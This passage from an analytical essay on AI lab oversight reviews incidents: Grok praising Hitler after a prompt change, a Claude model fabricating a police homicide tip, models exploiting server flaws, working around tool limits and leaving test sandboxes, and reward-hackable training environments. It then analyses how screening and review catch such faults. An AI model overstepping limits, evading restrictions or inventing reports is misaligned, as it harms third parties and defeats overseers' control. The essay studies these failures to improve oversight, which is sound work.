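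The second incident began late on 7 July, less than two months after the first. Engineers updated code that ran before the Grok bot composed its replies. According to xAI's explanation of 12 July, the update unexpectedly added a set of outdated instructions to the prompt. These included a statement that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct and an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. When users wrote extremist posts, Grok gave extremist replies. It praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

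xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and suspended the bot's posts that day, 16 hours after the update went live. To find the cause, staff removed instructions one at a time and watched what happened. They then deleted the outdated code and restructured the system around it. xAI has not described what tests the update had to pass.

This account of the cause is not settled. On 6 July, xAI had added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and it removed the line on 8 July. xAI blamed the outdated instructions instead. Only xAI had run the experiments, so its explanation deserves some weight, but it also had an obvious interest in blaming a bug rather than a deliberate choice.

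The safeguards xAI announced in May governed who could edit the prompt. If xAI's account is right, they would not have prevented the July incident, because other code could add text to the prompt on its way to the model without anyone editing it. Staff reviewing that update would have seen a change to supporting code that didn't mention politics. They could have caught the problem by testing the finished bot on a few hundred hostile posts before release. The round-the-clock team may have helped shorten the incident, but on a network as public as X, users would have found it quickly anyway.

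### Claude on other people's websites

An AI model can also do something unwanted where few people are looking. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models on real systems. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

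The best-documented case began when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Anthropic barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company.

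On 18 July 2026, the model reached a Philadelphia police page that had a form for tips about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, and submitted the form. The page contained no description of a suspect.

The list of forbidden actions was clearly written with harm in mind, and most items on it are things a cautious person would worry about on a shopping site or social network. The word "destructive" was meant to cover the rest, but filling in a form does not look destructive, and on most pages it wouldn't be. The harm came from combining that gap with live internet access and a random choice of pages. Sooner or later, the model would reach a form where a made-up answer could mislead a murder investigation, and it could fill in that form without breaking any of its instructions.

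Anthropic attributes most of the other behaviour in its account to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. The tip is different because, as far as anyone has reported, there was no obstacle. Anthropic is changing its training to make such misbehaviour less likely, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), but a model that gives up more readily when blocked might still fill in a form that nobody told it to avoid.

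Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reported that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic notified the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police, who had not known about the tip until then, found it in their records, marked as spam and never passed on to investigators. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

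Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. This seems right for the tip, but only because a spam filter blocked it. The case was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. If the filter had let the tip through, detectives might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist, and they could not have known that the tip came from a test until Anthropic told them.

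After the discovery, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". This response is much broader than adding forms to the forbidden list, and probably better, because the next random page might also have posed a danger that nobody had listed. Without live access, some tests become less realistic or have to wait.

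### Who decided, and how long it took

| Case | Who decided | Way of failing | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4: graders saw reasoning | Apparently nobody; priorities were unclear | Unnoticed | Not published |
| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Mythos Preview: larger grading error | Probably the builders of training environments | Unnoticed | Not published; long enough to affect three models |
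| GPT-5 models: graders saw reasoning | Not published | Unnoticed | Not published; found by scanning past runs |
| GPT-4o update | The people approving the launch | Doubts heard and overruled | About two days after the rollout ended |
| Grok, May 2025 | One person, bypassing review | None of the three | Within hours |
| Grok, July 2025 | Engineers updating other code | Unnoticed, on xAI's account | Less than 16 hours |
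| Claude's police tip | Whoever wrote the test's instructions | Unnoticed | 72 days |

Labs caught the three faults in public products within hours or days, and the others took far longer where the time is known. The main reason is that outsiders could see the public faults, and how carefully each lab was looking had little to do with it. Millions of people use ChatGPT and read X, and they complain in public when a chatbot starts flattering them or praising Hitler. Nobody outside Anthropic could see what its graders were reading. The police had the false tip in their records but could not have recognised it as Anthropic's. Often only the lab's own monitoring will reveal a mistake in a change to training or internal tests, so a lab that reviews product launches more strictly than training changes may have its priorities backwards. One reason to review product changes more strictly, however,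 is that they can hurt many people before the lab reacts.

"Unnoticed" is the most common entry, whereas in the Hugging Face incident staff had seen much of the trouble as it developed. I would not read too much into this contrast. Saying that nobody noticed is also the least embarrassing explanation for a company, since it implies that no one ignored a warning. For most of these cases, outsiders have only the lab's account, and the early public accounts of the Hugging Face incident also suggested that nobody had noticed.

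Labs also tend to fix the specific fault that just occurred. xAI tightened control of the prompt, but its next failure came through other code. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched the transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations for similar break-ins. A search of that kind would probably have missed the false tip, sent twelve days before Anthropic announced the results, because the tip came from a test of ordinary web browsing.

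### Learning only from the failures that labs disclose

These cases alone can't show which warning signs are reliable. In the GPT-4o case, testers felt uneasy before the launch. To judge whether unease is a useful signal, we would need to know how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, and how often they felt nothing before a bad one. By its own count, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but it has not published what testers thought of the others. If they had found every update slightly off, their doubts in April carried almost no information, and the managers who overruled them acted more reasonably than it now appears.

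The same gap affects every row of the table. xAI's engineers presumably change the code around Grok all the time, and Anthropic's staff write instructions for many tests. Nearly all of this work does no harm, and nobody publishes an account of it. Much of it would share features with the failures, such as wide reach or a missing test. A rule built only from the failures could catch every case on the list and still be useless, because it would also stop thousands of harmless changes.

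Anthropic has published a rare figure for how many events it searched. Fortune (2026) reported that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude might have been able to get online and found three incidents of the model getting out of a test environment and onto the open internet, or about one in 47,000. This figure counts model runs rather than staff decisions. One engineer's choice of a network setting may affect thousands of runs, so the three incidents could come from three decisions or from one.

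The number of cases in the numerator was also too low. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout* reports that Anthropic later discovered a fourth case of unauthorised access to outside systems, dating from January. Its earlier scan of transcripts had missed the case even though the company knew what it was looking for, and decisions whose harm nobody has thought to search for don't appear in any count.

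Disclosure also distorts comparisons between labs. Anthropic accounts for three of the seven rows, and Google DeepMind for none. Anthropic may make more mistakes, or it may publish more of them, as Redwood Research acknowledged when it thanked the company for its openness while criticising its processes. xAI had little choice about explaining Grok's replies because they were public, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI could probably have kept quiet about what their graders had seen. Ranking labs by their number of known failures therefore favours those that investigate and disclose the least.

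A single failure of this kind is still enough to show that a review of prompt edits can miss a change to the prompt, that a well-liked update can be harmful, or that a lab can repeat an error it has already found. Collecting more of these failures would not show how often they happen, or how many harmless changes a lab would have to examine to catch the next harmful one.

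## The arithmetic of sorting decisions

Three numbers determine how many harmless decisions a lab has to examine for each consequential one it catches. The base rate is the share of all decisions that are in fact consequential. Sensitivity is the share of consequential decisions that a screen flags, and specificity is the share of harmless decisions that it leaves alone. Bayes' rule combines them into the share of flags that are real:

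share of flags that are real = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

In an invented example, staff at a lab make 2,000 reviewable decisions a week, of which 4 are consequential, so the base rate is 0.2%. A first screen, such as a written rule, catches 80% of the consequential decisions and flags 5% of the harmless ones. As a second screen, a person quickly checks each flagged decision and sends 90% of the consequential ones and 10% of the harmless ones to the lab's leaders.

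| Stage | Consequential | Harmless | Total | Share consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 4 | 1,996 | 2,000 | 0.2% |
| Flagged by the first screen | 3.2 | 99.8 | 103 | 3% |
| Sent to leadership | 2.9 | 10 | 13 | 22% |

The first screen wrongly flags 5% of harmless decisions, but 97% of its flags are false alarms because harmless decisions outnumber consequential ones by 499 to 1. People who see only the 5% figure tend to expect a much smaller share of false alarms. Computer security researchers call this mistake the base-rate fallacy, after a paper that Stefan Axelsson published in 2000 on detecting intruders in networks. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) repeats Axelsson's example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. About 100 healthy people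 test positive for every person who has the disease, so someone who tests positive has roughly a 1% chance of having it. The 2022 paper's own detector of malicious commands still produced many more false alarms than expected.

According to Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, the field still has no clear idea how low a "low" false alarm rate must be. For half the flags to be real in the invented example, the first screen could flag only about 3 of the 1,996 harmless decisions, or 0.16% instead of 5%. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that raising the threshold for flagging removes false alarms quickly at first but also starts to lose real targets, so the share of flags that are real can level off.

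The second screen makes the leaders' job manageable, since they get 13 decisions a week and nearly 3 of them matter. But both screens now have to flag a decision before it reaches the leaders, so the overall sensitivity is 80% of 90%, or 72%, and the lab misses 1.1 consequential decisions a week instead of 0.8. Using two screens side by side, and passing on any decision that either one flags, raises both sensitivity and the number of false alarms. If each screen were as accurate as the first and their errors were independent, together they would catch 96% of consequential decisions and raise about 195 false alarms. In practice, the errors are rarely independent, because people who design screens tend to overlook the same things.

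### When a review is worth its cost

A review pays for itself when p × L × r > c, where p is the chance that the decision leads to harm, L is the size of the harm, r is the fraction of that harm the review would prevent, and c is the cost of the review, including the delay. If L is $10 million, r is 0.5 and c is $500, a review pays for itself when p is above 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

That threshold is very low. If each of the four consequential decisions would do $10 million of harm, the average p in the example, 0.2%, is twenty times the threshold. Even the decisions the first screen did not flag have an average p of 0.04%. By this rule the lab should review all 2,000 decisions, and if each review takes two hours, it would need 100 people reviewing full time. Few labs could find 100 people who know enough about training, security and evaluations to do it well.

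When reviewers' time is short, each review displaces another, so the lab should rank decisions by p × L × r per hour of reviewing, start at the top and stop when the hours run out. A less dangerous decision can then come first because it is quicker to review. For example, if two decisions have the same L and r, reviewing one with a p of 1% that takes ten hours averts $5,000 of expected harm per hour, while reviewing one with a p of 0.2% that takes one hour averts $10,000.

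All of these inputs are guesses, and L is probably the least reliable, because the harm from a bad decision at an AI lab could range from a wasted afternoon to a catastrophe. Errors in L affect the ranking less than the threshold. If a lab underestimates every L by a factor of ten, its threshold is badly wrong but its ranking stays the same. The ranking fails when the errors are uneven, for instance when staff can picture a security breach but not a model learning to hide its reasoning.

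Good ranking can save a lot of review work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, possibly because the second system gave a better indication of which answers were doubtful. A lab would want the same from an automated risk score.

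### Risk matrices can rank risks wrongly

Estimating p and L for every decision takes time, so many organisations use a risk matrix instead. This is a grid with likelihood categories on one axis and severity categories on the other, and each cell is coloured green for low priority, yellow for medium or red for high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, proved that such grids can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. He also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

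The Eight to Late blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the proof. If risk means likelihood times severity, then all combinations with the same risk lie on a curve that slopes down across the grid. The cell borders are vertical and horizontal, so they can't follow the curve, and some cells contain points on both sides of it. Cox set three modest conditions. Every red risk should be larger than every green one, a small increase should not turn green directly into red, and equal risks should get the same colour as far as a grid allows. With both scales running from 0 to 1, only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix meets all three conditions. The column for low severity and the row for low likelihood are green, the cell where both are high is red, and the rest are yellow.

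Even this matrix rates some smaller risks above larger ones. A risk with a likelihood and severity of 0.35 falls in the middle cell and is yellow, although its product is 0.12. A risk with a likelihood of 0.32 and a severity of 0.98 is green, although its product is 0.31.

The green row puts unlikely harms in the lowest category, however severe they would be. This is awkward for an AI lab, because many of the decisions it most needs to catch are unlikely to do harm, but the harm could be severe. Bands that increase tenfold at each step reduce the problem, but a single cell can then hold two risks that differ by a factor of nearly 100. Very different risks can also share an incident severity level.

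Cox's most damaging result concerns lists in which the more likely risks are less severe. Suppose likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, and a two-by-two matrix divides each scale at 0.5. Risks with both numbers below 0.5 go in the lowest cell, but their likelihood times severity is above 0.125, and every risk that the matrix rates higher has a smaller product. When comparing a risk in the lowest cell with one rated higher, the matrix is therefore always wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

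Real lists are seldom this tidy, and a matrix can still get people to discuss a risk they would otherwise ignore. But organisations' matrices are often less consistent than the mathematics allows. A review of oil-industry papers in the Journal of Petroleum Technology found that most coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) proposes a way to make a matrix coherent and to check its warnings against what happened. Taggart and Wilke, who work at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, start from probability forecasts, which weather services produce every day but labs mostly lack for their own decisions.

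### Queues grow quickly when reviewers are nearly full

Suppose one reviewer handles the first screen's 103 flags, spends an average of 20 minutes on each and has 40 hours a week. The work takes about 34 hours, which leaves about six hours spare. Some flags still have to wait, because they arrive at irregular times and some take much longer to review than others. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average wait before a review starts is the average review time multiplied by u ÷ (1 − u), where u is the share of the reviewer's time spent on reviews.

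| Flags per week | Reviewer's time in use | Average wait, in working hours |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 20 minutes |
| 103 | 86% | 2 hours |
| 113 | 94% | 5 hours |
| 118 | 98% | 20 hours |

Going from 103 flags a week to 118 adds 15% to the reviewer's work but makes the wait almost ten times as long. Idle time on Monday can't be used for a rush on Thursday, and a reviewer with little spare time needs days to clear a backlog. At 120 flags or more, the queue keeps growing. A lab could cause this by loosening the first screen to catch more consequential decisions. If the screen then caught 85% of them but flagged 6% of harmless decisions instead of 5%, the reviewer would get 123 flags a week.

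The exact waits depend on the model's assumptions. They would be shorter than the table shows if several reviewers shared one queue, and longer if there were a rush of changes before a product launch. Delay also reduces r, because a reviewer who reaches a change after the training run has finished can avert less of the harm. Reviewing the highest-ranked flags first protects the most urgent ones, but in an overloaded queue the lowest-ranked may never be reviewed. A reviewer's five free hours a week keep the queue short, so a manager who is tempted to fill them with other work would make the waits longer.

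### People miss what they rarely see

The calculations so far treat sensitivity as fixed, but a reviewer's sensitivity can fall when real problems are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found the same pattern with driving hazards, baggage images, mammograms and skin lesions.

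One early replication suggested that people would miss fewer rare targets if they could correct their answers. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff had 20 people look for tools among other objects. Misses rose from 10% to 31% as tools became rare, but only from 4% to 10% among people who could press a key to reverse their previous answer, a statistically insignificant increase. Many had seen the tool but answered "absent" too fast. Fleck and Mitroff therefore doubted that rarity explained misses by radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan rather than three.

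Radiologists also missed more when cancer was rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, they missed 12%, and all six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The two readings also differed in other ways, because the second took place in a laboratory and the readers knew it was a study. But people would probably try harder when they think the patients are real, which would have led to fewer misses in the clinic.

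Consequential decisions may be even harder to catch because they come in many kinds, each rarer than consequential decisions as a whole. Mitroff and Biggs studied millions of searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted illegal items 92% of the time when the items appeared in more than 1% of searches, but 27% of the time when they appeared in less than 0.15%. A reviewer who has learned to look for missing access controls may miss a grader that can read a model's reasoning.

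Adding reviewers does not always help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), pooling people's judgements usually reduced misses, but not in one condition where targets were rare and individuals missed more than half of them. The reason is arithmetic. If three independent reviewers each miss 30% of problems, a majority vote misses 22%, but if each misses 60%, the vote misses 65%.

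Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets more often. Searchers may give up sooner, or they may demand stronger evidence before saying yes, which is usually sensible when something is rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and, in most of their analyses, attributed most of the effect to drifting attention. If they are right, shorter stretches of reviewing might help.

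Reading a code change takes minutes of reasoning, so the percentages from visual search may not apply to a lab. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) is closer to a lab's situation because its participants oversaw the work of AI agents. They often missed defects that caused no visible error, and were highly confident anyway. They resolved 12 of 24 such defects right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These counts are small, but they suggest the extra care after an incident could be short-lived. In the worked example, if rarity lowered the second screen's sensitivity from 90% to 70%, the two screens together would catch 56% of consequential decisions instead of 72%.

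### Alarm fatigue

Hospital staff can stop responding to alarms when most of them are false, a problem known as alarm fatigue. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days from the monitors of 461 intensive care patients. Each bed produced 187 audible alarms a day. Specialists checked 12,671 alarms that signalled an abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. The press reported in 2010 that a hospital patient had died after repeated alarms for a low heart rate, which nobody working on the unit recalled hearing.

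Researchers at a children's hospital filmed 36 nurses to see whether useless alarms slow their responses. On the general ward, only 1.0% of alarms required action. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* estimates that nurses took 7.7 minutes to respond when the same patient had set off fewer than 30 useless alarms in the previous two hours, 11.5 minutes after 30 to 79, and 15.6 minutes after 80 or more. The median hardly changed and was shortest in the last group. The increase came from the slow responses. After 80 or more useless alarms, a quarter of alarms went unanswered for about 58 minutes or longer. The study was too small to rule out other explanations, such as nurses being busier when alarms are frequent.

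Nurses respond faster when an alarm seems more serious. In a larger study, *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio, Holmes and colleagues, 2017), nurses took over 10 minutes on average to respond. They took 1.2 minutes when the alarm was for a lethal heart rhythm, and response times rose by 15% with each hour of a shift, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. Responding faster to lethal rhythms looks like sensible triage by people who know that most alarms mean nothing, though it depends on the alarm's label being right. OpenAI's on-call staff may have triaged the port-sweep alert on 27 June in a similar way.

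Fatigue also seems to depend less on total workload than on how many alerts people see at once and how often those alerts repeat. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined how 112 primary care clinicians responded to more than a million computer reminders. Each additional reminder per visit went with a 30% drop in the chance that a clinician accepted one, and repeated reminders about the same patient with a further drop. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and responses to new reminders did not decline over time. This suggests removing duplicates and giving people fewer flags at once, rather than redesigning old alerts to look new. However, clinicians are sometimes right to reject a reminder, so a lower acceptance rate doesn't prove worse care.

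*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection* recommends accepting extra false alarms for human analysts to sort through, rather than missing real attacks. This is good advice only while the analysts keep checking properly. If 3% of a first screen's flags are real, that share falls between the 1% of alarms that were real on the children's ward and the 13% in the same hospital's intensive care unit, and nurses in both units responded to alarms more slowly.

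### Auditing decisions that nobody flagged

A lab can look for misses by examining a random sample of the decisions that its screen let through. In the example, the first screen leaves 1,897 decisions unflagged each week, of which an average of 0.8 are consequential. Auditing 100 of them each week would find a consequential one about every 24 weeks. This assumes that auditors can recognise a consequential decision, which is doubtful if its effects have not yet appeared.

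Most weeks the audit will find nothing, which is only weak evidence that few consequential decisions were missed. If 3% of unflagged decisions were consequential, a sample of 100 would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.97 to the power of 100). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a rule to surgeons: after no bad events in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, with 95% confidence. One clean audit of 100 is therefore consistent with up to 57 misses a week, although the lab in the example makes only four consequential decisions a week. To bring the upper limit down to the true rate of 0.04%, the lab would need to audit about 7,100 decisions in a row without finding a miss, which would take 71 weeks.

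Planting known cases measures sensitivity much faster. Evans and colleagues suggested that hospitals could do this routinely, and airport security already does. Many countries require software that projects fake weapons into images of real bags and tells screeners afterwards whether they caught them. If a lab planted 50 faulty changes and reviewers caught 40, it could estimate their sensitivity to such faults at roughly 70% to 90%. The lab would also need a reliable way to stop the planted faults from taking effect, as the mammogram study had to intercept reports on patients who did not exist.

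Planted cases may improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) mixed 50 targets with feedback into 250 ordinary searches, and people found more of the rare real targets. Several other remedies had failed in earlier experiments, including making people wait before answering. But planting targets mostly helped people find targets that resembled the planted ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that in earlier work by Wolfe's group, bursts of common targets with feedback also increased false alarms. A lab can plant only mistakes it has already imagined, so random audits remain useful for finding the others, though they find them slowly.

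### Inputs that labs have not published

No frontier lab appears to have published the numbers needed to replace the invented ones. These include how many reviewable decisions its staff make, what share turn out to be consequential, how many of those its screens catch, and how many harmless ones they flag. There is also no public data on how long reviews take, how busy the reviewers are or what random audits have found. The closest available figure comes from Anthropic's search of model runs for network breakouts, which found three and missed at least one, so its sensitivity was at most 75%.

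Labs could count flags, review hours and waiting times from records they probably already keep. The base rate is much harder to measure, and the example depends heavily on it. With 40 consequential decisions a week instead of 4, about 25% of the first screen's flags would be real, compared with 0.3% if there were only 0.4 a week. The reviewer would get 130 flags at the higher rate and 100 at the lower, so the lab could infer very little about the base rate from the number of flags alone.

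## Rules for which changes get a full safety review

In the worked example, a written rule cut 2,000 decisions a week to 103. Somebody has to write that rule before anyone knows which decisions will matter, and engineers in different teams have to interpret it the same way.

Under a simple screening rule, an engineer who wants to keep training transcripts for 7 days instead of 30 submits a short description of the change, the systems it affects and her reason for making it. She also answers a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the change shortens or removes a record, whether it alters what a grader or monitor can see, and whether other teams depend on the setting. If any answer is yes, the change goes to reviewers who have the knowledge to judge it and the authority to refuse it. If every answer is no, she can go ahead after the usual check by a colleague, and her answers stay on file.

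The wording of the questions matters because a "no" lets the change go ahead without a full review. If the only question were whether the change could affect safety, an engineer who didn't know that investigators read the records would honestly answer no. She could still answer a narrower question, such as whether the change shortens a record. But narrow questions cover only what their writers thought of. For example, Anthropic's list of forbidden actions for Claude left out submitting forms.

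### What starts an assessment under the labs' policies

The labs' best-known rules for which changes get a full safety review are in their safety frameworks, the published policies on how they test models for severe risks and what they must do about the results. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, commits the company to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months, whether or not it has released anything new. Between reports, Anthropic must analyse the risks of any model it releases and judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model kept inside the company, it must do the same analysis within 30 days of determining that the model's risks from sabotage or automated research significantly exceed those of the models already analysed.

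The policy gives no number for "significantly". The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decides how to interpret it. Earlier versions relied more on measurable criteria. Version 2 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method, or after six months' worth of further training and other improvements. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model with its standard safeguards if the assessment found it "sufficiently far away" from the dangerous thresholds.

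Countable triggers have drawbacks too. A deadline is easy to check from outside, but it can push people to finish a poor assessment on time. Anthropic (2026) records in its history of the policy that it once finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It doubled the interval to six months, partly because it thought rushing would produce worse tests.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, applies whenever the company deploys or updates a model that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, if this would create risks that no existing safeguards report addresses. One such threshold is the ability to speed up AI research as much as giving every researcher a capable engineering assistant would. Examples of covered deployments include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, any agent that substantially advances the frontier (even if only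 staff use it), and changes in how people can use a model that mean existing reports no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that reviews test results, decides ambiguous cases.

The framework covers smaller updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This is circular, because somebody has to test an update, or notice something odd about it, before knowing that the framework covers it. The circularity is less serious when tests are easy to run. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it was automating more of its evaluations because its models now improve often, sometimes without a major new training run. A footnote to the framework adds that a model fine-tuned or compressed from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a jump in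 capability. These rules may soon change. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said after the Hugging Face incident that it was rewriting them.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on "early warning" tests, with an alert threshold set below the capability that worries the company. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. They also run lighter tests at trigger points they define themselves, such as a certain amount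 of training or wider access for users. They must update their report to the regulator when they have reasonable grounds to think a change has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. The code's examples of such changes include further training, access to new tools and heavier use of computing power when the model answers.

Under several of these rules, labs compare a model with the last one that was assessed rather than with last week's version. This is sensible because if each of five updates makes a model 4% better on some scale, none looks significant next to the one before, but together they make it 22% better.

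### Everyday changes that fall outside

The frameworks are mostly about what a model can do, but many of the failures in the earlier sections began with a change that didn't affect the model's abilities, or affected them in ways nobody was measuring.

| Everyday change | Would it start an assessment? |
|---|---|
| New line in a system prompt | Rarely; only if it changes the product enough to undermine the existing safety case |
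| Edit to reward code | Not when an engineer makes it; perhaps later, if tests find a jump in capability |
| Looser network access in an evaluation | No trigger mentions it |
| New model that only staff use | Sometimes, depending on the lab's judgement of its capability or risk |

The edits to Grok's prompt and the instructions that let Claude submit forms would probably not have triggered a full review under any of the four frameworks. Even when a new model does trigger an assessment, a lab can overlook an everyday setting. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such gap. Anthropic uses automated filters, called classifiers, to stop its models helping anyone build a biological weapon. For eleven months from May 2025, these filters did not run on contractors' chats. The gap opened when Anthropic first deployed models with these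 filters, so there was a new model to assess. But testing what a model can do does not show whether its filters are running for everyone who uses it. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report, which suggests that regularly scheduled reports are useful. Anthropic's policy requires them to cover departures from the safeguards described in earlier reports, even when nothing has triggered a separate analysis. However, a report can come months after the fault.

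The largest of these gaps is models that only staff use, and it is growing. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) points out that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. The company also has an internal "Model 2", apparently stronger than its best public model at the time, that it does not plan to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). On 30 November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). The pause may well make the public safer, but it means a rule tied to release will seldom apply to the company's strongest models.

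Anthropic's trigger for internal models is a partial answer, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on a review before internal deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, covers internal models less fully. It applies to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model might get around human oversight.

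Even a trigger written for internal models can depend on whether a threshold is met by a model or by the company as a whole. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model did not meet its threshold for AI speeding up AI research. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) argues in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true. But under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic must have an outside reviewer examine a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a model that crosses this threshold. The distinction could therefore determine whether an outsider reviews the report.

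The public frameworks give little detail about how a small change gets from ordinary checks, such as code review, to a fuller one. Labs also describe those ordinary checks in less detail than the frameworks. They could fairly reply that they wrote the frameworks for catastrophic risks and never meant them to control every settings file. Putting each prompt edit through a process designed to assess risks such as bioweapons would exhaust the reviewers within days.

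### A lab's rule for reward code

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of one such check. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were producing reinforcement learning environments faster than they could vet them. Automated reviewers flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide each case, and people could not keep up with the faults. The company had also traced its accidental grading of chains of thought to several misconfigurations in code that had grown messy over time.

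In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying code, and every reward and environment now has to meet an agreed specification. Technical measures also make it harder to expose a model's reasoning to a grader. Environment owners used the pause to test and repair their environments, and each repaired environment had to pass a rebuilt review before it could be used in another training run.

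During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from impossible tasks to rewards that a model could collect by cheating. This is far above the 0.2% base rate in the worked example, although the two figures measure different things. Most faulty environments probably did little damage individually, but Anthropic has some evidence that many of them together matter. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have done so. In simulated tests, this model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while the company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

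The new review also misses problems. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in training longer. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing flags. A specification helps by replacing questions that are partly a matter of opinion, such as whether a reward "encourages cheating," with ones that software can check, such as whether a grader's input contains the model's reasoning.

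### Who needed the joint safety board's approval?

A rule can also fail because people disagree about whether it applies, or never ask anyone who could settle the question. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had a joint board to review the safety of releases. Two reported disputes about the board concern versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model.

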